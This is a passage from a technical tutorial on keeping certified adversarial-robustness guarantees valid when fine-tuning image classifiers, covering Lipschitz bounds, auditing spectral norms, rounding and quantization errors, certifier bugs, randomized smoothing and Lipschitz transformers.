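We can still work out an upper limit for a frozen backbone $g$. Suppose a new head correctly classifies two images $x$ and $x'$ from different classes and certifies them with radii $r$ and $r'$, using the distance their features can move. Every feature vector within $r$ of $g(x)$ then belongs to the first class, and every one within $r'$ of $g(x')$ belongs to the second. These two regions can't overlap, so

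$$r + r' \le \|g(x) - g(x')\|.$$

If the features are only 0.2 apart, no head can certify both images at 36/255, because that requires a distance of at least 0.282. Béthune and colleagues make the same point about the images themselves, showing that an image's certified radius is at most half the distance to the nearest image with a different label. A 1-Lipschitz backbone cannot increase the distance between two images, and may reduce it considerably if training made the backbone insensitive to the details that distinguish the new classes.

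Before training a head, the fine-tuner can therefore compute the features of the new images and measure each image's distance in feature space to its nearest neighbour from another class. If many of these distances are below 0.282, a frozen backbone will leave many images without a useful certificate, and it's better to train some of the backbone's layers. Large distances are a good sign, but a simple head may still be unable to place its boundary halfway between the classes.

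A proper transfer experiment would compare the fine-tuned network with one of the same architecture trained from scratch on the new dataset. It would need to compare them over a range of temperatures, because a higher CRA at a single temperature might only mean that fine-tuning had traded away more clean accuracy.

### Forgetting the old task

Fine-tuning on new data can make a network forget what it learned from the old data, and the Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent this. Since a certificate only proves that a prediction is stable, a network that has forgotten an old class can misclassify its images with large, valid radii. Misclassification is certain if the new head has no output for the old classes. For example, a network fine-tuned from animals to vehicles must classify every cat image as a vehicle, and it may certify that prediction at 72/255. A large radius therefore doesn't show that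 the input belongs to the new task.

If the network keeps its old classes and their scores, the bound on $S$ limits forgetting. An old image that the network classified correctly with a radius of at least $\varepsilon + S$ still has the correct class and a radius of at least $\varepsilon$ afterwards. If $S$ bounds the change in the scores for all the old images, then

$$\mathrm{CRA}_{\text{after}}(\varepsilon) \ge \mathrm{CRA}_{\text{before}}(\varepsilon + S).$$

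Suppose a network starts with the CRA of the largest LipNeXt in the CIFAR-10 rows above, and fine-tuning moves its scores by at most 36/255. Its accuracy on the old test images is then at least 81.7%, its CRA at 36/255 is at least 68.6%, and its CRA at 72/255 is at least 55.8%. Old predictions with larger original radii can withstand more fine-tuning. This is a reason to pretrain a network for a larger radius than the original task needs when later fine-tuning is expected.

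Ordinary fine-tuning will usually exceed this allowance, and it is not known how much a 1-Lipschitz network then forgets. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (2020) describes a method that learns each task in a separate subspace and keeps the weight matrices orthogonal to reduce interference between tasks. In standard image-classification tests, it performed considerably better than methods that replay stored examples. These results suggest that orthogonal layers can learn several tasks in sequence, but they concern forgetting, not certified radii.

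A fine-tuner who has kept some of the old data can mix it into the new training set with the same margin loss. Replaying old images this way may be especially useful in a 1-Lipschitz network. If two 1-Lipschitz networks differ by at most $s$ on an image, they differ by at most $s + 2\|\delta\|$ after a change $\delta$ to that image, because each network's scores can move by at most $\|\delta\|$. Keeping the scores on a stored image close to their old values therefore also limits how much they can change on nearby images, which adversarial training can't guarantee. Measuring how much certified accuracy remains still requires separate old test images, because the network could memorize the replayed ones.

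## Checking the certificate after fine-tuning

An audit should examine the network that will actually run, after any merging, export or change of number format, because each of these can change the weights. It has five steps:

1. List every operation between the original input and the class scores.
2. Find an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each operation.
3. Multiply the bounds of operations that run in sequence, and add those of parallel branches whose outputs the network sums.
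4. Recompute the margins and certified radii on test data from the new task.
5. Attack the certified inputs.

### Listing the operations

The list starts with the preprocessing before the first layer, because fine-tuning scripts often change it. Suppose a script enlarges 32 × 32 images to 224 × 224 by repeating pixels. Each pixel now appears 49 times, so the $\ell_2$ norm of any change to the image grows by a factor of $\sqrt{49} = 7$. If the script then divides every colour channel by a standard deviation of 0.25, the norm grows by another factor of 4. A radius of 0.283 at the first layer therefore corresponds to a radius of only about 0.01 in the original image.

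| Operation | Bound |
|---|---|
| Enlarging an image $s$ times in each direction by repeating pixels | $s$ |
| Dividing channels by their standard deviations | 1 divided by the smallest standard deviation |
| Dense layer | Largest singular value |
| Convolution with a stride | Bound for the same convolution without the stride |
| ReLU or MaxMin | 1 |
| Max pooling over windows that don't overlap | 1 |
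| Average pooling over separate 2 × 2 blocks | 1/2 |
| Sum of two parallel branches | Sum of the branches' bounds |
| Ordinary attention | None |

Attention, the central operation in transformers, multiplies parts of its input by one another. Brau and colleagues explain that its sensitivity therefore grows without limit as the inputs grow, so a single ordinary attention layer makes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants infinite.

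For custom activations and residual blocks, Boissin and colleagues compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, at many random and optimized points. If its spectral norm exceeds 1 at any of them, the layer isn't 1-Lipschitz. Finding no such point is evidence that the layer is 1-Lipschitz but doesn't prove it.

### Dense layers

The simplest way to check a dense layer's spectral norm is to compute all its singular values in 64-bit arithmetic, which takes about a second for a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns. Many programs instead use power iteration, as spectral normalization does. It estimates the norm as $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ for a vector $v$ that has been repeatedly multiplied by $W^\top W$. The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so the estimate approaches it from below and, apart from rounding, never exceeds it.

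The power iteration estimate can also converge slowly on the kind of matrix that fine-tuning produces. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs was orthogonal, and an adapter has stretched one direction by a factor of 1.1. If the starting vector has equal components in all 1,000 directions, the estimate after 10 steps is 1.0045, which makes the layer look almost unchanged. The estimate reaches 1.068 after 20 steps and 1.099 after 30.

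If software normalizes each of 20 layers by a norm estimate that is 3% too low, each normalized layer's true norm is $1/0.97$, and the product of the norms is about 1.84 instead of 1. With a margin of 0.4, the certified radius should then be 0.154, but the software reports 0.283.

Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the norm from above. It replaces the matrix with $M_{i+1} = M_i^\top M_i$, starting from $M_0 = W$, so each step squares every singular value. After $n$ steps, the bound is

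$$\|W\| \le \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n} = \Big(\sum_j \sigma_j^{2^{n+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{n+1}},$$

where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of $W$. The sum includes the largest singular value, so the result can't be smaller than it, and the largest term soon dominates the rest. In the example above, the bound is 1.24 after four steps, 1.12 after five and 1.10 after six.

However, no term dominates if the layer is exactly orthogonal. With 1,000 singular values of 1, the bound is still 1.055 after six steps, and the product over 20 such layers is 2.9. After 12 steps, the bound is 1.0008 and the product is 1.017. A quicker check for such layers uses $\|W\|^2 \le 1 + \|W^\top W - I\|_F$. If the Frobenius norm is 0.0001, the layer's spectral norm is at most 1.00005.

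### Convolutions and zero padding

For a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image, the auditor computes the spectral norm of the Fourier matrix for each frequency and takes the largest. With 64 channels and 32 × 32 images, there are 1,024 of these matrices, each 64 × 64.

Most networks pad the image with zeros instead, and the same calculation can then give too low a value. Take the kernel (1, 0, −1) on a row of six pixels. With wrapping, its norm is 1.732, but with zero padding it is 1.802. If the software divided the kernel by 1.732, the zero-padded layer would still stretch some inputs by 4%. The norm with zero padding can't exceed the largest value over all possible frequencies, which is 2 for this kernel. But a row of six pixels has only six frequencies, and the peak lies between two of them. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*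 found in its measurements that the difference between the two kinds of padding grows with the kernel and shrinks as the image gets larger. <br>

That 2023 paper compares the two values for every convolution in ResNet18, a common image network. Such comparisons are reassuring, but they don't replace a bound.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, prove a correction for the gap between frequencies. A simpler version works with exact singular values. If the auditor pads a $k \times k$ kernel to $N \times N$ before the Fourier transform, with $k$ odd and $N > 2(k-1)$, then

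$$\text{norm with zero padding} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 2(k-1)/N}} \times \text{largest norm among the blocks}.$$

$N$ can be larger than the image. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the correction falls from 1.069 with $N = 32$ to 1.002 with $N = 1024$. Delattre and colleagues print a smaller factor than their proof supports, because they insert the polynomial's degree into an inequality that requires twice the degree.

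They also describe a method that needs no correction. It convolves the kernel with a reversed copy of itself, adds up the absolute values of the result for each input channel, and takes the square root of the largest sum. For (1, 0, −1), the convolution gives (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1). The absolute values add up to 4, so the bound is 2. The method's bounds hold for every image size. If a kernel is orthogonal at every frequency, as in BCOP, the convolution gives 1 at the centre and zero elsewhere, so one round proves a bound of 1 up to rounding. For other kernels, further rounds of convolution tighten the bound.

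In tests on random kernels with zero padding, Delattre and colleagues found that power iteration could still underestimate the true norm after 100 steps.

Boissin and colleagues check their own software by building the full matrix of each convolution on 8 × 8 images and computing its singular values. Small images make padding errors easy to see. They note that the proofs for SOC assume circular padding, while its original code pads with zeros. The mismatch is probably harmless, because with zero padding a skew-symmetric kernel still gives a skew-symmetric matrix, whose exponential is orthogonal.

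### Truncated series, merged weights and quantization

The audit has to use the matrix that the software computes, even if the paper's formula gives an orthogonal one. A truncated series can be very accurate or badly wrong, depending on how many terms it has and the size of its input. SOC's twelve-term exponential is off by about one part in 100,000 even if poor scaling leaves the skew-symmetric matrix with a norm of 2, but the short series in common adapter software can break the bound for large rotations.

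Merging an adapter into the pretrained weights rounds the result to the storage format. If rounding changes each entry of the merged matrix $W$ by at most a fraction $u$, its spectral norm can rise by at most $u\|W\|_F$. A 1,024 × 1,024 orthogonal matrix has $\|W\|_F = 32$, so the worst-case increase is about 0.000002 in 32-bit format, 0.016 in float16 and 0.125 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with less precision than float16. Real rounding errors mostly cancel, so the increase is usually far smaller. The auditor can measure the merged matrix's spectral norm directly.

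Quantization to 8 bits is coarser. If the largest entry of this matrix is 0.156, adjacent values are about 0.0012 apart. If the rounding errors are random, they raise the spectral norm by about 1.6%. Over 20 such layers, the Lipschitz bound becomes 1.37, so a margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of 0.206 instead of 0.283.

Many quantized networks also round the values passed between layers, and spectral norms don't account for this rounding. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) cites earlier evidence that verifiers designed for floating-point networks don't necessarily work for quantized ones.

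### Errors in the certifier

A certifier is a program, so it can contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes three flaws in the code for GloRo, the training method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021).

The certifier's most damaging flaw was in the power iteration it used to estimate Lipschitz constants. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 0.000000001 to a vector's length before normalizing it, which is negligible for ordinary weights but not for very small ones. The researchers took a digit classifier with ordinary training, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged but made the estimated Lipschitz constants far too small. The certifier reported a CRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, yet attacks within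 that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

Another flaw made the code certify an input at every radius if all its class scores were equal, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary. The third flaw was that extremely small weights could make the computed Lipschitz constant round to zero, so the code again certified every radius.

The verified replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and the Dafny proof covers its code. On unmanipulated networks, it certified nearly the same share of test images as the flawed program: 95.74% compared with 95.76% on handwritten digits, and 46.12% compared with 46.42% on CIFAR-10. Because exact arithmetic is slow, computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but certifying each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds.

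### Rounding while the network runs

Even this certifier assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that rounding can make the scores for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant holds for the network as it actually runs.

We can instead suppose that the network's computed scores are within a distance $e$ of their exact values for every input within the stated radius. The measured margin may then be too high by up to $\sqrt2\,e$, and the margin after an attack may be too low by up to the same amount. For $L = 1$, this reduces the proved radius from $r$ to $r - 2e$. The same correction works when values between layers are quantized, if we can bound the effect on the scores.

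Murray uses a more detailed version of this argument, with a separate error for each pair of classes. The method bounds the rounding error layer by layer and checks that no number becomes too large for the format. It also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions.

Murray tested whether rounding can invalidate a certificate by searching for points very close to the decision boundaries of three networks. The exact-arithmetic certifier gave these points tiny radii, some of which were false.

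| Number format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| float32 | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| float64 | $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |

The float32 errors are far too small to matter at 36/255, but the largest float16 radius is about 6% of that distance. Murray also searched around ordinary test images at the usual radii and found no false certificates for the original float32 networks.

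Murray produced false certificates by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound, but neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the useful signal. Accuracy stayed at 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to create such biases, but anyone who downloads a network from an untrusted source should check for them.

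Certifiers for other kinds of networks have similar problems. Jin and colleagues searched for adversarial examples at the edge of certified regions. The β-CROWN verifier wrongly certified 53 of the 2,078 distances they tested, and a verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 for a normally trained network. Many of the rounding errors were tiny, such as one in the 13th decimal place. But in a linear model with inputs in the billions, the error in the radius reached about 1,000, so subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius doesn't always work.

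Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds both outwards. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. Interval arithmetic covers rounding in the calculation of the radius, whereas Murray's correction also covers rounding in the network at every nearby input.

Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt trains in low precision to save computation, so the validity of its bound depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline. An auditor should measure the final matrices in higher precision, then account separately for the number format in which the network runs.

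### Recomputing the radii

Once the auditor has the bounds, they run the new test images through the deployed network in evaluation mode. For a new linear head, they must use the row-difference certificate and multiply the length of each difference by the backbone's bound.

New datasets often have small test sets, so the result also needs an error range. With 500 test images and a CRA of 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends about four percentage points either way. The sample size affects how precisely we can estimate the share of certified images, not whether an individual certificate holds.

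### What attacks can show

If an attack changes a prediction within its certified radius, the certificate is false. Before concluding this, the auditor should use 64-bit arithmetic to confirm that the distance between the original input and the attacked input, after any clipping or rounding of pixel values, is within the radius. If every attack tried fails, the certificate may still be false, because another attack might succeed.

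Attacks are good at revealing large errors. If the code reports a radius of 2.12 when the correct one is 0.25, an attack at a distance of 1 has a good chance of succeeding. Attacks are much less likely to reveal moderate errors. With the 20 underestimated norms, the code reports a radius of 0.283 when the proof supports only 0.154, but the nearest adversarial example may be further away than both. Jin and colleagues found that standard attacks also miss violations caused by rounding, so they tested many neighbouring floating-point values for each promising change.

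The auditor can also test the attack by increasing its perturbation limit well beyond the certified radius, where it should start to change predictions. If it never does, even at very large distances, the attack probably isn't working.

True robust accuracy lies between CRA and accuracy under attack at the same radius, so CRA can understate it by at most the gap between the two. If the gap is small, both are close to the true value. A large gap may come from a loose bound, a weak attack or both.

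*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* reports a small gap between certified robustness and robustness to attacks. At a radius of 0.3, the certifier approved 95.74% of 10,000 digit images, and several attacks failed to change the predictions for 97.46%. This leaves 172 images that were neither certified nor changed by an attack. Both percentages count stable predictions, whether or not they are correct. The gap can be much wider. In the small CIFAR-10 network of Béthune and colleagues, it ranged from about 5 to 37 percentage points, depending on the temperature.

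*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* measured the same kind of gap for networks that label every pixel. On 500 photographs of pets, the gap widened as the allowed change grew. One reason is that the certificate accounts for every change in the scores within a certain distance, including combinations that no change to the image can produce.

### Symptoms and likely causes

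| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Radii grow suddenly after a head is replaced | The code assumes that the new head is 1-Lipschitz | Lengths of the differences between the head's rows |
| Radii keep growing during fine-tuning while accuracy stays flat | The optimizer is changing stored weights without their map | Singular values of every trained layer |
| Radii grow by a constant factor after a change in preprocessing | The audit leaves out resizing or channel scaling | Distances measured on the original image |
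| The computed constant is zero or extremely small | Underflow, or a flawed normalization step | The same norm in 64-bit arithmetic |
| An input with tied scores receives a certificate | The code handles ties incorrectly | A test input with equal scores |
| A convolution passes the Fourier check but stretches some images | Zero padding, or too few frequencies | The full matrix on a small image |
| Scores and radii shrink sharply after an adapter is merged | A truncated series is shrinking the signal | Smallest and largest singular values of the merged layer |
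| Certificates fail only after conversion to a smaller number format | Rounding or quantization | Norms of the converted weights, and changes in the scores |
| Radii are small, but every bound is correct | Small margins on the new classes | The training loss, its temperature and the amount of data |
| CRA is far below accuracy under attack | A loose bound, a weak attack or both | Tighter bounds and stronger attacks |

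## Certifying a fine-tuned network that was not built to be Lipschitz

The audit in the previous section needs a small bound for every operation, which most pretrained models don't have. The bound of an ordinary convolutional network is usually too large to be useful, and an ordinary transformer has none. The fine-tuner can still get certificates by taking a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of each image, by using a solver to prove each prediction separately, or by rebuilding the network so that its bound shrinks. These methods differ mainly in how much work the fine-tuner has to repeat after each change to the weights.

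### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new one that decides by majority vote. The software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the image, runs $f$ on the noisy copy and records the class. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most frequent class. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The result of the vote can't change within the radius

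$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, the simpler value $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is also a safe radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$, it is 0.32 for $p_A = 0.9$ and only 0.06 for $p_A = 0.6$.

To see why the formula works, note that moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of votes for the winning class can't change much. In the worst case, $f$ divides the images with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and the share after the move is

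$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big).$$

With $p_A = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and a change of length 0.1, at least 81% of the copies still vote for the same class. The class keeps its majority as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive, which gives the radius. The proof doesn't use the weights of $f$, so it holds for any network, including a transformer. The noise in effect imposes a Lipschitz bound from outside the network, because $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$.

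The theorem therefore still holds after fine-tuning, but $p_A$ changes, and the software can only estimate it from a sample. *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* uses 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance that a radius is too large. Certifying 10,000 test images this way takes a billion passes through the network, compared with 10,000 for a 1-Lipschitz network, and produces up to ten false certificates on average. After any update, even one that changes only the biases, the fine-tuner has to estimate the radii again.

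Using fewer copies would save time, but it would also reduce the largest radius the software can certify. When $\sigma$ is 0.25 and all copies agree, the software can certify a radius of 0.95 with 100,000 copies but only 0.62 with 1,000.

After a very small update that keeps the same classes, the new network can be certified by reusing the old value of $p_A$. If the old and new networks disagree on at most a share $\zeta$ of the noisy copies, $p_A$ can fall by at most $\zeta$. If they agree on all of 1,000 fresh copies, $\zeta$ is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence, so an old value of $p_A = 0.9$ is still at least 0.893, and the radius falls from 0.320 to 0.311. The check takes 2,000 passes instead of 100,000, but the error probabilities of the two estimates add. After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks will usually disagree too often for this to help.

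The certificate applies only to the vote. If the deployed system runs the network once per image to save time, its predictions have no certificate.

### Learning to handle noise before fine-tuning

A network trained only on clean images is usually poor at classifying noisy ones, so smoothing can certify little from its votes. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) found that three well-known methods of training for noise were about 5, 21 and 46 times slower than ordinary training on a ResNet-110. It reduces this training time by using an existing robust network to guide the training of each new one.

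It would be even better to learn robustness to noise once, during pretraining, and then fine-tune as usual. *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* tested this by pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy, followed by certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. "Noisy" means $\sigma = 0.25$, and "mixed" means clean images plus images at several noise levels.

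| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | All weights trained | Only the head trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8% / 10.1% | 94.3% / 10.1% |
| Clean | Noisy | 77.6% / 69.4% | 23.8% / 16.5% |
| Noisy | Clean | 94.4% / 21.6% | 84.8% / 65.9% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 83.1% / 72.6% | 77.9% / 72.6% |
| Mixed | Clean, one epoch | 96.6% / 65.9% | 94.7% / 65.3% |
| Mixed | Clean | 98.0% / 71.4% | 96.0% / 67.3% |

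The result in the first row is about what guessing among ten classes would give. In the third row, fine-tuning all the weights on clean images removes most of the certified accuracy, while freezing the backbone preserves it. Adversarially trained models behaved the same way. Mixed pretraining avoids this loss without freezing any weights. According to the paper, the network then needs only small adjustments because it has already learned to process clean images alongside noisy ones.

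On CIFAR-100, one epoch of fine-tuning on clean images gave certified accuracies of 41.9% at a radius of 0.25 and 27.0% at 0.5. A network trained from scratch on noisy images reached 33.6% and 22.8% at the same radii. The fine-tuned model's clean accuracy of 79.4% appears to come from a single pass on each clean image, while the vote used for certification was correct for only 54.6% of the images.

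Whether the transfer worked depended on the normalization layer. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 12.3% with batch normalization and 71.4% with layer normalization, although both networks had about 98% clean accuracy. Batch normalization computes its statistics from clean and noisy images together during mixed pretraining, but from clean images alone during fine-tuning, so it rescales the same image differently. Layer normalization avoids this because it uses only the current image. Layer normalization would ruin a Lipschitz certificate, but it can be used here because smoothing doesn't limit how sensitive a layer may be.

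### Adapters trained on noisy images

If the available model was never trained on noisy images, the fine-tuner can add a part that is. *Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) freezes a pretrained feature extractor and trains a small adapter beside it. Both receive the same noisy image, and a new head classifies the sum of their features. The adapter and head are trained on images at one noise level.

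The adapter adds about 0.3 million parameters to a large vision transformer with 304 million. With the adapter, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 65.1% at a radius of 1, compared with 51.8% for ordinary smoothing and 63.2% for DiffSmooth, which first removes noise with a diffusion model. At a radius of 2, the adapter reached 36.7%, slightly below DiffSmooth's 37.6%.

An adapter may work only near the noise level it was trained for. With a smaller transformer on ImageNet, an adapter trained at $\sigma = 0.25$ had 75.8% accuracy at that level, 37.5% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 1. An ensemble of three adapters had 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% at the same three levels.

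The CIFAR-10 results are harder to believe. Deng and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92.8% at a radius of 1, compared with 37.7% for the best competing method in the same table. Differences in preprocessing can produce gaps of this size. If the software added the noise after the sevenfold enlargement from the audit example, a radius of 1 would correspond to only 0.14 in the original image. Anyone relying on these numbers should check whether the noise was added before or after the enlargement.

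### Smoothing the features

Ordinary smoothing certifies a complete classifier, so replacing the head means sampling again. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the features instead. Their encoder $f$ outputs a feature vector of length 1, and the software averages these vectors over many noisy copies. The stability of an image's features is

$$\hat S(x) = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x + \text{noise}),\, f(x)\big)\big]\Big).$$

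This score is 1 if noise never changes the direction of the features. It is an average over Gaussian noise of a number between 0 and 1, so the argument for ordinary smoothing also limits how fast it can fall. For every attack of length at most $\varepsilon$, the cosine between the averaged features of the attacked image and the original features is at least

$$2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big) - 1,$$

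provided that this number is positive. With $\hat S = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the cosine is at least 0.57.

Suppose a head stores one vector $t_k$ of length 1 per class and predicts the class whose vector has the largest cosine $a_k$ with the features. To reach the boundary between the predicted class $y$ and a rival $k$, the features have to turn until their cosine with the original features falls to

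$$\gamma_k = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a_y - a_k)^2}{\|t_y - t_k\|^2}}.$$

The fraction is the square of the row-difference ratio that gives a linear head its certificate. If $\gamma$ is the largest $\gamma_k$, the certified radius is

$$\sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\tfrac{1 + \gamma}{2}\big)\Big).$$

With $\hat S = 0.995$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a ratio of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.65, and a ratio of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.13.

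This helps with fine-tuning because $\hat S$ doesn't depend on the class vectors. If the encoder stays frozen, the fine-tuner can store the score for each test image and compute radii for any new set of class vectors without more sampling. Once fine-tuning changes the encoder, or adds a trained layer between it and the class vectors, the stored scores no longer apply.

Xia and colleagues tested frozen encoders from three models that match images with text. The encoders were not very stable under noise, so they added a trained denoiser before each encoder and a small correction network after it. For CLIP at $\sigma = 0.5$, this raised the average radius, within which the cosine similarity provably stays above 0.5, from 0.10 to 0.46.

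With a trained classification head on ImageNet, the CLIP system had certified accuracies of 72.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.0% at 1. Ordinary smoothing of the same encoder reached 73.3% and 53.0%, so certifying through the features lowered certified accuracy only slightly. The test used only 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which makes it much easier than Deng and colleagues' test. Certified accuracy was lower when the system matched photographs to captions without a trained head. SigLIP 2, the best encoder, reached 20.6% at a radius of 0.25 with $\sigma = 0.25$. Many captions have similar meanings, so their vectors lie close together and the ratios are small.

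### Why a proof belongs to one set of weights

A formal verifier takes a network, an image and a radius, and tries to prove without sampling that no change to the image within that radius alters the prediction. It bounds the values inside the network, layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose, it can split the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular ReLU is active. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so recent verifiers solve a simplified problem and sometimes return "unknown".

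These proofs use the exact weights, so they may not hold after fine-tuning. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ and one hidden value $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x + 0.1)$, and the predicted class leads its rival by $1 - 1.5h$. If $x$ stays between −0.1 and 0.1, then $h$ stays between 0 and 0.5, so the lead is at least 0.25, which proves the prediction at $x = 0$. If fine-tuning changes 1.5 to 2.1, the lead at $x = 0$ falls only from 0.85 to 0.79, so testing the clean input would barely reveal a problem. But the lead at $x = 0.1$ is now −0.05, which changes the prediction there and invalidates the proof.

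The limits on $h$ are still correct, however, because the weights before $h$ did not change. If the fine-tuner freezes the early layers, a verifier can reuse its stored limits for the same image and radius and redo only the later layers. Some updates leave the whole proof intact. In this example, the lead stays positive for any final weight that is at least 0 and less than 2. In a deep network without a Lipschitz bound, small changes in many layers can quickly use up this slack. A verifier can reuse its old list of cases, but it has to prove each case again for the new weights.

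### Reusing the votes

*Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to randomized smoothing, which the paper also calls verification. The method stores the network's intermediate results for the noisy images of the pretraining task. It then updates only a small share of the weights for the new task and computes only what the update adds to the stored results. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25 for updates that changed whole channels.

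| Weights updated | Certified accuracy | With the two additions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53.4% | 57.0% | 92.1% |
| 8% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| 16% | 58.8% | 60.9% | 55.4% |
| 64% | 60.3% | 61.6% | 15.8% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0% |

The two additions are a penalty on changes to each neuron's range of values and a procedure that repeatedly reselects which weights to update. With both, updating 8% of the weights lowers certified accuracy by 1.6 points and cuts the time by almost three quarters. The method also works well with little data. In an experiment on recognizing facial attributes that used 1% of the training data for each new attribute, training from scratch gave 39.2% certified accuracy. Updating 2% of the pretrained weights gave 53.1%, and updating all of them gave 54.2%.

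The savings apply only when both tasks use the same images, for instance when someone labels an existing collection of faces for a new attribute, because a new dataset has no stored results to reuse.

There is also a question about what the faster calculation certifies. Suppose fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta$, and changes in earlier layers turn its input from $h$ into $h'$. The new output, leaving out the bias, is

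$$(W + \Delta)h' = Wh + W(h' - h) + \Delta h'.$$

The software has stored $Wh$, and $\Delta h'$ takes little computation because most of $\Delta$ is zero. But $W(h' - h)$ can take a lot once earlier updates have changed many of the inputs. As the paper describes it, the method adds only $\Delta h'$ to the stored result. If the code also omits $W(h' - h)$, the votes come from a slightly different function, and the certificate doesn't apply to the ordinary fine-tuned network.

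Freezing all the early layers avoids this problem, because $h' = h$ up to the first updated layer. The fine-tuner can then store the features that enter that layer and rerun only the rest of the network. With 2,048 features in 32-bit format, 100,000 noisy copies take about 0.8 GB per image, and 1,000 copies take about 8 MB. The fine-tuner can't use the same noise samples to train or choose between models, because the confidence calculation is valid only if the network doesn't depend on them.

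### Attention and bounds added later

The remaining option is to give a pretrained network a smaller Lipschitz bound. Attention is the main obstacle in a transformer. An attention layer receives vectors called tokens, which represent parts of the image, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of the tokens, so ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound.

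Take three tokens with one number each, $s$, $R$ and $-R$, and let the layer compute the first output by weighting each token $x_j$ in proportion to $e^{s x_j}$. At $s = 0$, the positive and negative tokens cancel and the output is zero. Its rate of change with $s$ is

$$\frac{1 + 2R^2}{3},$$

which is 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. Since $R$ can be as large as we like, no single constant covers all inputs. A limited range of inputs does have a finite constant, but it may be far too large to use.

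Some designs replace the dot product in attention with the negative squared distance between tokens. This makes attention Lipschitz, but according to Brau and colleagues, the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer instead uses a scaled cosine similarity, replaces layer normalization, and reduces the weight of the residual branches. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider existing Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

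*CertViT* starts with a pretrained transformer, replaces its attention layers with distance-based ones, and trains the replacements. It then processes each layer separately, alternating between a step that moves every weight towards zero and a step that keeps the layer's outputs close to the original ones. Finally, it fine-tunes the whole network to recover accuracy. The table shows some of the ImageNet results, with the margin a prediction needs to be certified at 36/255.

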